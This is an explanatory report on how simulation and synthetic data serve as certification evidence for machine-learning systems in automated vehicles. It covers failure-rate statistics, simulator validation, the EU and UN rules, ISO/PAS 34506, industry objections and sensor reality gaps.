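# Simulation and Synthetic Data as Evidence for Certifying Safety-Critical Machine Learning

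## Why simulated evidence is used, and what it must show

Simulation uses a computer model to imitate a real process. Synthetic data are images or sensor readings generated by a computer rather than recorded by a camera, radar or scanner. Developers of cars, aircraft and medical devices use both to build and test products that contain machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from examples. They also submit the results to the authorities who decide whether such products may be sold. Simulated tests are cheap, injure nobody and can be repeated exactly, but the model of the world they rely on may be wrong in a way that matters.

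### Certification and the safety case

Certifying a product means officially confirming that it meets the safety requirements for its kind. A type-approval authority does this for a new car model in Europe, the Federal Aviation Administration for an American aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration for many medical devices. Certifying a simple part mostly means testing it under known conditions. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the research institute RAND, gives the curtain air bag as an example. Engineers measure how fast and how fully it inflates across a range of temperatures and impacts, then run crash tests in a laboratory. A laboratory can recreate the conditions an air bag meets because there are few of them.

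The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require manufacturers to do more than pass the usual tests. They must also document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. The regulation cites the complexity of these systems as the reason.

Such documentation often takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, describes its own as an explanation of the system, the methods and metrics for validating it, and the results of the validation tests. A safety case starts with a general claim, such as "this shuttle is acceptably safe on these campus roads, by day, below 30 km/h". The road type, light and speed make up the shuttle's operational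 design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which its makers intend it to work. More specific claims follow, such as that the cameras detect a pedestrian at 40 metres, and each needs evidence.

An authority can reject a piece of evidence, or it can accept the evidence but reject the inference from it to the claim. A developer earns certification credit when the authority accepts evidence in place of a test or analysis it would otherwise require. Simulation is most useful when it earns this credit, because the simulated results then replace test drives, flights or patient studies.

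### Why a learned component is hard to certify

In conventional software, a reviewer can trace each line of code back to the requirement it serves. To build a learned component, engineers collect labelled examples, and a training algorithm adjusts millions of numerical parameters until the outputs match the labels. A reviewer cannot find a line among those parameters to check against a rule such as "a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian".

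Nobody can fully specify, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like, so the closest thing to a specification is the training data. This conflicts with older safety standards. ISO 26262, the main standard for failures in a car's electrical and electronic systems, is based on the assumption that engineers can specify everything the system should do. A pedestrian detector with no bug and no broken part can still miss a person in a dark coat, report a person who is not there, mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist, or misjudge someone's speed. Reading the code does not reveal these errors, so the evidence has to come largely from running the detector many times and counting them.

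### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose that a system passes n independent tests without a failure, and that each test had the same unknown probability p of failing. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely the run, and statisticians look for the value at which its probability drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than about once in a hundred tests.

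Kalra and Paddock applied the calculation to driving by treating each mile as a test. In 2013 American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated car does no worse, its developer needs 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The required distance falls to about 64 million miles at 50 per cent confidence, which car makers sometimes accept for components, and rises to about 420 million at 99 per cent.

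These figures assume no deaths, and a single death raises the mileage needed for 95 per cent confidence to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent takes 8.8 billion miles. A fleet that really was 20 per cent safer than human drivers would need more than 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it, which would take the same hundred cars 518 years. The failure-free requirement is lower for more common events, at 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

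In 2016 the 275 million miles looked out of reach, since Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The target has hardly changed. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which corresponds to 272 million miles without a fatality.

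Waymo's total mileage is still too small for a statistically significant result on deaths, as the company itself states. The total also combines many software releases, driven in five metropolitan areas with little snow. The mileage does support a claim about more common harms. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But all this evidence came after the cars were on the road. An authority cannot use it to decide whether to allow the first car, and it is weaker evidence about next month's software than about last year's.

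So developers turn to simulation. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), a paper on industrial simulation, gives the usual reasons: for complex systems, it costs less than physical testing and lets engineers test earlier. Kalra and Paddock list simulation among the methods that could supplement road driving, but warn that some uncertainty will remain whatever the method. Regulators also consider simulation alongside other evidence. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a French government paper, describes a United Nations approach that combines simulation with audits, track tests and tests in real traffic. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the guidance for the UN regulation on automated driving systems includes a framework for judging simulations.

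Developers cannot simply add simulated miles to real ones. If a developer simulates a billion miles without a death, the 3/n rule gives a bound on the death rate inside the simulator. Applying that bound to real roads requires separate evidence that the simulator matches them. There are statistical methods for combining a few real tests with many simulated ones.

### Four uses, four claims

Developers use simulation and synthetic data for four different jobs, and success at one is not evidence of success at another.

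Adding training data is the least contentious use of synthetic data. A team with too few photographs of children running into the road at dusk can generate more and mix them with the real ones. No safety claim needs to depend on the realism of these images. If they are poor, the trained component will perform badly, and the team will notice as long as it tests on real data kept out of training. The authority can then judge the result of that test.

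Synthetic images must meet a higher standard when they are used to test a component, because the score then depends on them. A developer might render 10,000 pedestrians in varied clothing, light and positions, and report how many the detector found. This is an open-loop test, meaning that the developer fixes the inputs in advance and the detector's output does not affect the next image. The score supports a claim about the detector alone, and only if the detector errs on rendered pedestrians about as often as on real ones, and for similar reasons.

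A detector's score does not establish whether the car is safe. Two detectors that each miss a pedestrian in 60 frames of a one-minute video, shot at 30 frames per second, get the same score. But one might miss a single frame every second, which the rest of the system can easily compensate for, while the other loses the pedestrian for two seconds straight. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, lists as an open research problem how to determine when guarantees about components support a claim about the whole system.

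In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next. When the simulated car brakes, for example, it approaches the pedestrian more slowly and the driver behind reacts. Such a test can support a claim about behaviour, such as that the car avoids a collision when someone steps out 25 metres ahead. It also depends on more of the simulator, because the brakes, the tyres and the other road users must all respond as they would in reality. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026), which covers simulators that are themselves neural networks, points out that visual realism scores don't measure how the simulated world responds to a particular action.

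To find rare failures, developers use an algorithm that varies conditions such as a pedestrian's walking speed, the angle of the sun or the position of a parked van, and moves towards the combinations that bring the car closest to a crash. If engineers then reproduce one of these crashes on a test track, they have proved a defect, however crude the simulator was. A search that finds nothing proves much less. The 3/n rule does not apply to it, because the algorithm selects hard cases instead of sampling cases in proportion to how often they occur on the road.

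### Model, software, hardware and vehicle in the loop

The system under test is the component or vehicle whose behaviour the test should reveal. The models and software around it form the virtual test environment, which some regulations call a virtual toolchain. As development proceeds, engineers move the boundary between the two by replacing simulated parts with real ones. The European Union's regulation on automated vehicles defines four such set-ups.

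| Set-up | Real part | Simulated part |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | An early version of the algorithm, in a high-level modelling tool | Computer hardware, vehicle, sensors, road and traffic |
| Software in the loop | Executable code close to the final version, on an ordinary computer | Vehicle, sensors, road and traffic |
| Hardware in the loop | The final hardware of one subsystem, running the final software | The signals that enter and leave that hardware |
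| Vehicle in the loop | A complete test vehicle, on a test bed or track | Some or all of the surroundings, such as other traffic |

In automatic emergency braking, for example, each test set-up can reveal different faults. Model-in-the-loop testing can reveal that the rule for when to brake leaves too little distance. Running the actual code may expose a programming error, such as using metres in one place and feet in another. The final control unit may need a tenth of a second longer than planned, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. Testing the complete vehicle adds the effects of real brakes, real tyres and a body that pitches forward and tilts the camera.

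Tests become slower and more expensive as they move from software to a vehicle, so developers run very many in software and few with a vehicle. Even a test with a vehicle leaves the real camera's response to a real person untested if the pedestrian reaches the driving software as an artificial signal.

### Correct software and a correct picture of the world

A virtual test environment needs two separate kinds of checking. One is verification, which the European Union defines as determining how far a simulation model complies with its own specifications, including the mathematics behind it. Verification covers both programming and numerical errors. For example, a simulator that updates every half second moves a car travelling at 130 km/h forward 18 metres per step. If it checks for collisions only at each step, a car four or five metres long can pass through a pedestrian undetected between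 steps.

Validation means determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. This requires real-world measurements, which engineers may use to compare how often the simulated and real sensors detect an object, how position and speed change over time, or when the car starts to brake.

A simulator can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose it correctly computes braking distance as speed squared divided by twice the product of friction and gravity. If it uses a friction coefficient of 0.8, typical of dry asphalt, it predicts that a car at 50 km/h will stop in about 12 metres. On a wet road where the true coefficient is 0.4, the car needs about 25 metres. Code review won't find this error because the code implements the formula correctly. Engineers can correct it by calibration, which means adjusting the model's parameters until it agrees with measurements.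 They then need new measurements for validation, because agreement with the data used for tuning is weak evidence that the model is accurate.

Validation covers a simulator only for its intended use. A tyre model that engineers have checked on wet asphalt supports claims about wet braking, but not claims about laser sensors in fog. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* describes the established principle as sufficiency, meaning that the simulator must be accurate enough for the declared purpose but need not be as realistic as possible. If it is not accurate enough, its results no longer represent real behaviour and the whole evaluation fails. Pictures that look convincing to people are therefore weak evidence. The important quantity is the reality gap, the difference between a simulated observation or test result and its real counterpart. Researchers can measure it by recording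 the same scenes with real and simulated sensors.

If the checks go well, the environment gains credibility, which is justified trust that it is good enough for a particular claim. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* examines whether trust in the separate models is enough to trust a simulation assembled from them. There is good reason to doubt this, because a camera model and a rain model may each match their measurements while neither includes the drops that settle on the lens.

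### False passes and false alarms

Simulated tests can be wrong in two ways. In a false pass, the system passes a test in simulation that it would fail in reality. For example, if the simulated camera has no glare, a car might detect every pedestrian in simulation but miss one in low winter sun. In a false alarm, the system fails a test in simulation that it would pass in reality. If the simulator draws heavy rain as solid grey streaks, the car might mistake them for an obstacle and brake, which it would not do in real rain.

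A false pass can put an approved but dangerous product on the road. A false alarm wastes engineering time and can also lead engineers to miss real failures, because a team that has traced fifty failures to poorly simulated rain may dismiss the next one without investigating it.

The two errors can also cancel out in the overall failure rate. Suppose engineers run 1,000 scenarios both in simulation and on a track, and the car fails 20 in each. The simulator has the failure rate right, at 2 per cent. But if only 5 of the failures are the same, the simulator has produced 15 false alarms and 15 false passes, missing three quarters of the real failures. Engineers can find these errors only by running paired tests, with the same scenario in simulation and in reality, and comparing the results one by one.

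## The rules for accepting virtual tests of automated driving

A manufacturer can count a simulated test drive toward certification only if it convinces an authority that the simulator is credible for that test. The European Union wrote detailed rules for this in 2022. The United Nations has since produced its own through the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), where governments agree on technical requirements for vehicles. WP.29 works under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 Agreement recognise one another's type approvals. Under the 1998 Agreement, WP.29 produces global technical regulations, which countries without type approval, such as the United States, can also adopt into their own law. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes voluntary standards, added a specification for virtual test environments in October 2026.

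| Text | What it covers | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles in set areas or on set routes, and automated parking | In force; amended in March 2026 |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance, with a human driver responsible throughout | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems in cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles | Not yet in force; countries may object until 30 January 2027 |
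| UN Global Technical Regulation on automated driving | Automated driving systems, under the 1998 Agreement | Established on 24 June 2026; takes effect through national law |
| ISO/PAS 34506 | The virtual test environment itself | Published on 7 October 2026; voluntary |

### Purpose and scope

The EU rules on simulators are in Part 4 of Annex III to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They list five properties that make a simulation credible: capability, accuracy in reproducing measured data, correctness of its data and algorithms, usability by trained staff, and fitness for the vehicle and operating conditions in question.

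Suppose the maker of a campus shuttle wants to use simulation instead of several hundred track runs in which the shuttle brakes from 30 km/h for a pedestrian. The manufacturer first describes the whole toolchain, the objective of the test and how the results will support its safety argument. It explains its modelling assumptions and how faithful each model has to be. It must also justify its tolerance, the difference between simulated and real results that it considers acceptable for this objective.

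The manufacturer then lists the scenarios it used for validation, with limits on each parameter. For the shuttle, the list might cover adults walking at 3 to 8 km/h, in daylight, on dry asphalt. These limits matter because the assessment ends by defining an envelope within which the manufacturer may use the simulator. Yet the Commission also expects the validation scenarios to be good enough that the toolchain will perform in the same way outside them. That expectation is reasonable between tested points, since a simulator that matches reality for pedestrians at 3, 5 and 8 km/h will probably match it at 6. Wet asphalt is different, because measurements on a dry road don't show whether the tyre model is right in the wet. Part 4 has no rule for separating these cases, so the authority must judge how far the validation extends.

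The manufacturer rates each model or tool by how badly people could be hurt if it were wrong and by how much its results influence the driving system. These ratings determine whether the tool needs a full credibility assessment, needs one at the assessor's discretion, or needs none. The shuttle's brake model clearly needs a full assessment, while a program that only draws charts of the results probably needs none.

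### Versions, data and staff

Simulators change often. If a manufacturer ran half its tests on one release and half on the next, after a programmer had altered the tyre model, the two sets of results would not be comparable. The manufacturer therefore has to store every version used for certification data and be able to trace each result to the version and hardware that produced it. For each release, it records what changed and which internal review accepted the change.

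Many traffic models also use random numbers, so two runs of the same scenario differ. The manufacturer must measure this variation and be able to repeat any run exactly, which in practice means saving the starting value of the random-number generator. An assessor who doubts one near miss among 10,000 simulated runs can then ask to see that run again.

The manufacturer also documents the real measurements it used to calibrate and validate the simulator, including defects such as noise, bias or a low sampling rate. For instance, if a receiver logs the shuttle's position ten times a second, the shuttle moves 0.83 metres between readings at 30 km/h, so engineers cannot use that log alone to confirm a braking distance to within a few centimetres. The data must also cover the functions that the toolchain imitates, so thorough braking measurements do not support the camera model.

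The Commission includes staff competence because people who do not know a simulator's limits can misuse it or misread its results. The manufacturer has to show why it trusts the team that validates the toolchain and the team that uses it to test the vehicle. It can do this by following the principles of ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, or something similar. It also has to explain why it trusts any models or data it buys from outside.

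One sentence about staff is ambiguous. It forbids the authority to substitute its judgment on the teams' expertise "with that of the manufacturer". Taken literally, this means that the authority must form its own view instead of adopting the manufacturer's. The more usual legal phrase, "substitute its judgment for that of the manufacturer", would mean that the authority must defer. The preceding sentence bases the decision on the manufacturer's own demonstration, which suggests that the drafters meant the authority to defer. If so, an authority that doubted a simulation team's competence would have little power to act on that doubt alone.

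### Checking the simulator against physical tests

The manufacturer first verifies the simulation by testing the code, estimating the numerical errors and searching a wide range of inputs for combinations that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic. It also performs a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs slightly to find out which ones affect the result most.

The shuttle needs 4.4 metres to stop from 30 km/h when the friction coefficient is 0.8, according to the formula for braking distance. Raising the speed by 10 per cent lengthens this distance by 21 per cent, whereas lowering the friction by 10 per cent lengthens it by 11 per cent. The engineers should therefore measure speed with particular care. In a full simulator with hundreds of parameters, they can use the same kind of analysis to decide where to focus calibration.

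To validate the simulator, the manufacturer chooses the quantities to compare, such as detection rates, speeds or the moment when braking starts. The Commission also suggests time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. A shuttle travelling at 30 km/h towards a person standing 12.5 metres ahead has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. The manufacturer then sets statistical targets for how closely simulated and measured values should agree and shows that the simulator meets them.

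The manufacturer can make these comparisons at several levels. It can validate individual models of the weather, the camera or the brakes, the sensors together with their environment, the vehicle's motion together with its environment, or everything at once. The Commission accepts "one or more" of these, depending on the toolchain and its purpose. A manufacturer could therefore propose to validate each part without validating the whole, which is a weakness because models that are accurate separately can still give inaccurate results when combined. The authority can address this by carrying out physical tests of the complete integrated tool, but the Commission lets the authority decide whether to do so.

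### Uncertainty and safety margins

Even a validated simulator gives uncertain results, and the manufacturer has to estimate how uncertain they are. The uncertainty can come from the inputs, such as the shuttle's measured speed; from the model's parameters, such as the friction coefficient; and from the simplifications built into the model's structure. To estimate the uncertainty from these simplifications, engineers can model the same event in two different ways and compare the results.

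The manufacturer also tries to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is real variation, such as the difference in grip between patches of asphalt. Engineers can estimate it but not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as having measured grip at only three places on the campus, and more measurements will reduce it.

The engineers then carry all these uncertainties through the simulation to find how far off the final result could be. Suppose the shuttle's true speed could be as high as 31 km/h and the friction coefficient as low as 0.7. The braking distance would then be 5.4 metres instead of 4.4. A shuttle that stops half a metre from the pedestrian in the simulation passes the test, but a real one might hit the pedestrian. The manufacturer could guard against such false passes by counting a simulated stop as a pass only if it leaves at least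 a metre to spare.

The Commission calls for "proper safety margins" of this sort, depending on the uncertainty in the results, but does not specify their size or how unlikely the remaining error has to be. The one-metre margin above covers a worst case that the engineers chose themselves, and it does not account for uncertainty about when the brakes begin to act.

### Audit without a numerical threshold

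The manufacturer collects this evidence in what the Commission calls a simulation handbook. It delivers the handbook with the matching release of the simulator and the data produced, and keeps it up to date for as long as the simulator is in use. The authority reviews the handbook and may also audit the manufacturer by examining the documentation, running physical tests, or both.

Part 4 does not set a standard for how closely a simulator must match reality. The manufacturer defines the accuracy threshold during its own analysis and then shows that the simulator meets it. The same annex is much more specific about physical tests of the vehicle, which include a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist dummy crossing at 15 km/h, and a vehicle ahead that brakes to a standstill at 6 metres per second squared or more.

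There is a good reason not to set a single threshold. Suppose a simulated vehicle starts to brake 0.3 seconds earlier than the real one. The error is 2.5 metres for the shuttle at 30 km/h and 7.5 metres for an automated lorry at 90 km/h. How much either error matters depends on how much room the scenario leaves. The Commission explains that the framework has to be general enough for many kinds of simulation and many driving functions. This rules out a single threshold for everything, but it would still allow a table of thresholds for common uses, such as emergency braking for pedestrians at town speeds.

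A manufacturer that sets its own tolerance can first measure how well its simulator performs and then choose a value that the simulator meets. The main protection against this is the manufacturer's duty to justify the tolerance for the test objective. This works only if the assessor understands the subject well enough to reject a bad justification.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left Part 4 unchanged. The amendment covers automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. Until then, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year in the EU under a scheme for small series, and the European Commission chose to lift that limit for parking first. The amendment includes detailed test scenarios, such as placing the smallest object the system must detect at the foot of a ramp or behind a curve. The approval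 authority sets the pass and fail criteria for these scenarios based on the regulation's requirements, but the manufacturer proposes what counts as a good enough simulator.

### UN rules for assisted and automated driving

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which help to steer and control speed while a human driver remains responsible and must watch the road. In the text on the European Union's law website, its Annex 5 has the same title as Part 4 of the EU annex except for the type of system. The principles for judging a simulator thus apply to both assistance and automation. The consequences of an error differ, however, because an attentive driver may still brake in time if simulation fails to reveal a fault in an assistance system, while nobody on board a driverless shuttle has that task.

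Regulation 185 and the Global Technical Regulation extend the approach to automated driving in general. The UN texts took about ten years to complete. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page of official meeting records, WP.29 established the Global Technical Regulation on 24 June 2026. Twelve parties voted for it, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. WP.29 adopted Regulation 185 in the same week.

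The two texts have different legal effects. A United Nations notification dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) opened a six-month period for objections to Regulation 185. The regulation will count as adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 Agreement object. A party that objects, or that gives notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date, is not bound by it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a waiting time of roughly one month, which does not fit this procedure. The Global Technical Regulation has no comparable waiting period, but it binds nobody directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of it into national law. A party that finds it cannot do so gives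 WP.29 its reasons in writing.

The UN texts keep most of the EU's approach to simulators. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by Elliot London, an engineer at the simulator company rFpro, describes the draft. Manufacturers must document a toolchain's scope, limitations, assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors, and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. Simulation quality must be in proportion to the risk, but the draft set no required level of realism and no accuracy threshold. London suggests this is because a simulator's accuracy depends so heavily on how engineers configure it that two toolchains are very hard to compare. ASAM, which develops standards for vehicle simulation and testing, has a group working on common measures of simulation quality. rFpro belongs to it and, as a simulator vendor, has an interest in the outcome.

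The larger change is in how authorities weigh simulation together with other evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the global text requires virtual, track and real-world testing, along with a safety case and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes passages of Regulation 185 that direct assessors to judge whether the "combined coverage" of all three kinds of test supports the safety case. Coverage means how fully the tests represent the situations the vehicle will meet. Foretellix sells tools for measuring it. The manufacturer again sets the standard, because its safety case must explain the method, metrics and targets it used to decide that coverage was reasonable.

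The simulator's credibility matters more when coverage is combined. If the shuttle's maker tests braking on a dry track and in simulated rain, the three kinds of test together may cover the whole operational design domain, but the claim about rain depends entirely on the simulator.

On 10 June 2026, two weeks before the vote, a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs added paragraph 5.2.1.8.1 to the global text. It requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The draft that London describes already called for a statement of scope and limitations, but covering each toolchain matters because a developer may use more than one. For example, a developer may run a million traffic scenarios on a fast simulator with crude sensors and a few thousand on a slower one with a detailed camera model. With separate records, an assessor can tell whether the evidence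 for a claim about glare comes from the simulator that models glare.

Simulation records had also been a problem in May, when experts at GRVA, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles, found that the drafting group had left out the agreed content of a working paper and revised the texts. GlobalAutoRegs lists the paper as a proposal from OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, to clarify how manufacturers must retain data from validating a simulation.

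### Draft guidance and confirmatory tests

The UN rules contain few numbers, so much depends on how assessors interpret them. National experts are writing a guidance and interpretation document that explains each requirement and gives examples. GlobalAutoRegs describes a draft from May 2026 as adding no new obligations. In September, GRVA sent a revised version to WP.29 for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). If the timetable holds, Regulation 185 could enter into force about two months before the guidance is ready. Some governments had wanted an earlier date, while others warned that a change would disrupt their national consultations.

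Much of the drafting concerned confirmatory tests, which the authority runs or requests to check the manufacturer's evidence. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed that assessors consider the driving system, its operational design domain and the claims in the safety case when choosing scenarios. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it also proposed that assessors could run these tests virtually, within the capability of the toolchain. Another passage of draft guidance quoted by GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors ask for variations, such as changing the starting positions or the weather, and take the vehicle up to or past the edge of its design domain.

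According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International, an engineering standards body, wanted the guidance to state that confirmatory testing verifies whether the manufacturer's testing was accurate. A virtual confirmatory test can do this only in a limited sense. If the assessor repeats the shuttle scenario in the manufacturer's own simulator and gets the same result, the repeat test confirms that the manufacturer reported its results honestly and that the software runs as described. It cannot expose a false pass caused by the simulator, because the same faulty tyre model would produce the same short stop. To detect that error, the assessor needs a paired track test with a real shuttle. The June amendments clarify that the detailed rules for confirmatory track tests apply when an authority conducts or requires such tests, so track tests are not always mandatory.

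### ISO/PAS 34506 and other vehicle rules

ISO/PAS 34506, published on 7 October (ISO, 2026), provides a more formal scheme for qualifying virtual test environments used to evaluate automated driving. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. It sets out criteria and procedures for both open-loop and closed-loop set-ups. A draft from March, listed by ISO, gave model-, software-, hardware- and vehicle-in-the-loop testing as examples, so the scheme can apply from early software tests to tests with a complete car.

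ISO's scope excludes both the performance of the driving system and the validation of individual simulation models, such as those for sensors or vehicle dynamics. It makes sense to exclude driving performance, since a qualified environment can also show that a shuttle drives badly. Qualification therefore gives no reason to think that the shuttle is safe.

The exclusion of individual models has more practical effect. Assessing the assembled environment is sensible, because parts that work separately may not work together. But a developer that applies ISO/PAS 34506 still has to validate its radar, camera and tyre models by some other method. An error in one model might not affect the few scenarios used to qualify the whole environment, yet cause a false pass in others. For example, a set of scenarios at noon would not expose a camera model that handles low sun badly.

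TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) describes how to write a handbook for one sensor model and what it should contain, based on current interpretations of existing and draft rules, including the UN's. The handbook has to show that the model is credible within the simulator that uses it. TechWorks expects similar documents for the other parts of the toolchain.

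WP.29 is also considering virtual tests for vehicle rules unrelated to automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) summarises France's report on a workshop held on 7 May 2026 with up to 55 participants. Most participants wanted to start from the new automated-driving rules rather than UN Regulation 152, which covers automatic emergency braking. They favoured amending a resolution that serves both treaties and wanted virtual testing to remain an alternative to physical testing.

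The participants had not yet agreed on safety margins, credibility levels, the treatment of uncertainty, the skills auditors need or basic definitions, and France planned another workshop for 25 September. The automated-driving rules leave these same questions to manufacturers and assessors, so the new group now has to deal with them. They may be easier to settle for a narrow rule, where every manufacturer performs the same test and regulators can compare the simulated result with many physical ones.

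### Objections from consumers and car makers

In January 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for public comments on the technical merit of the requirements in the draft Global Technical Regulation, their fit with American safety standards and their effect on innovation. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA generally steps in after they are on sale.

Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests products, supported much of the draft but objected to combining safety cases with self-certification. It warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent review. It urged NHTSA to evaluate the claims itself, require independent experts to do so, or find another adequate way to review them. This concern applies especially to simulation, because the company that builds the vehicle may also build the simulator,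 set the tolerance and choose the validation scenarios. Consumer Reports also argued that the draft's benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most manufacturers selling cars in the United States, made the same complaint about the benchmark but supported ratification. It said the draft gave no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer could not know when it had tested enough. It also called the rules on simulation credibility "extremely prescriptive". It objected particularly to documenting the qualifications of individual staff, and wanted assessors to concentrate on whether the simulator's outputs are reliable. It warned that authorities in different countries might judge the same simulation evidence differently, and that none of them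 yet had the capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft envisaged.

The alliance makes two strong points. Staff qualifications are indirect evidence, and a well-designed set of paired tests shows more about a simulator than its operators' training records do. The lack of a benchmark is also a gap, which assessors will have to fill case by case. But if authorities lack expertise in simulation, that strengthens the case for independent experts. The alliance opposed mandatory review before vehicles go on the road, which it considered incompatible with the American system. It accepted that an independent perspective can strengthen safety assurance, but wanted manufacturers to be free to use reviewers from a separate part of their own organisation.

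Regulators say they deliberately left out fixed tests. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that the UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. With a fixed list of tests, a developer can train a system to pass the list without making it safer in other situations. OICA and CLEPA, which represent vehicle manufacturers and parts suppliers, praised the approach for leaving flexibility for innovation. Another aim is a common framework that avoids fragmented national rules, although China has told GRVA that its national regulation will build on the global text with more detailed provisions.

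When an authority relies on monitoring in service, it allows vehicles onto public roads with some uncertainty about their performance unresolved. Under the EU rules, a manufacturer must report safety-critical events without delay and submit a yearly report showing that the vehicles' performance on the road is consistent with what was assessed before approval. If the simulator overestimated the vehicles' safety, passengers and pedestrians are exposed to the extra risk before the reports reveal the error.

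How soon the reports would reveal a flaw in the simulator depends on how common the resulting harm is. If a manufacturer registers 1,500 shuttles at the start of each year, the limit for small series, and each covers 30,000 miles a year, the first year's fleet drives 45 million miles. By Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic, that fleet would need less than two weeks to cover the 1.6 million crash-free miles that show a rate of reported crashes no worse than that of human drivers. Showing the same for deaths takes 275 million miles without a fatality, which the fleet, growing each year, would need just over three years to cover. Monitoring could therefore expose within weeks a simulator that missed ordinary collisions, but one that missed a rare fatal scenario might go undetected for years.

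## The same road scenes seen by real and simulated sensors

Manufacturers have to justify how closely a simulator matches reality, and in a vehicle with learned detectors much of the mismatch comes from the sensors. The most direct way to measure this mismatch is to stage a scene on a test track, rebuild it in a simulator and run the same detector on both sets of data. These open-loop tests cover only the detector. Closed-loop comparisons, such as *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), are needed to check whether the car also brakes at the same moment.

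### How a simulator produces sensor data

A simulated camera image starts as a three-dimensional model of a scene's shapes, surface materials and light sources. NVIDIA, which sells simulation software for driving, divides its camera model into four stages. The software calculates the light in the scene, then how the lens bends it, how the image sensor converts it into electrical signals, and how the camera's processor turns those signals into a picture. An error at any stage changes the pixels that reach the detector.

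*TWICE Dataset* (Novicki Neto, Reway and colleagues, 2023) describes a test car whose camera takes images 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. In such an image, an adult is about 80 pixels tall at 40 metres and about 30 at 100 metres. A blur four pixels wide hardly matters at 40 metres, but at 100 metres it merges the legs with the road. If the virtual lens is perfectly sharp, distant pedestrians may be easier to detect in simulation than in reality.

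Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Deep Vision for Real and Synthetic Data*, added five such imperfections to synthetic street scenes: colour fringes, blur, exposure errors, noise and shifts in colour temperature. Detectors trained on the altered images performed better on real ones. This confirms that lens and sensor effects influence detectors, but the result concerns training, where varied imperfections are useful. A simulator used for testing has to reproduce the imperfections of one particular camera.

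Radar and lidar (a laser scanner) send out a signal and measure what returns. A car radar transmits at about 77 billion cycles per second. The echo from a pedestrian 40 metres away arrives after 0.27 millionths of a second, which gives the distance. If the pedestrian is walking towards the car at 1.4 metres per second, the echo's frequency is about 700 cycles per second higher than the transmitted signal's, which gives the speed. NVIDIA recommends validating each type of simulated sensor against its real counterpart.

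A simulator can compute those two numbers easily. The strength of the echo is harder, because it depends on the shape, angle and material of whatever the wave hits. A guard rail can also reflect the wave to a car and back, so the radar reports a second car where there is none. A simulator that follows only the direct path never produces these ghosts. Real radar data are also sparse and partly random, as *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception* (2021) points out, so two real readings of the same scene can differ. The paper described validating radar models as an unsolved problem.

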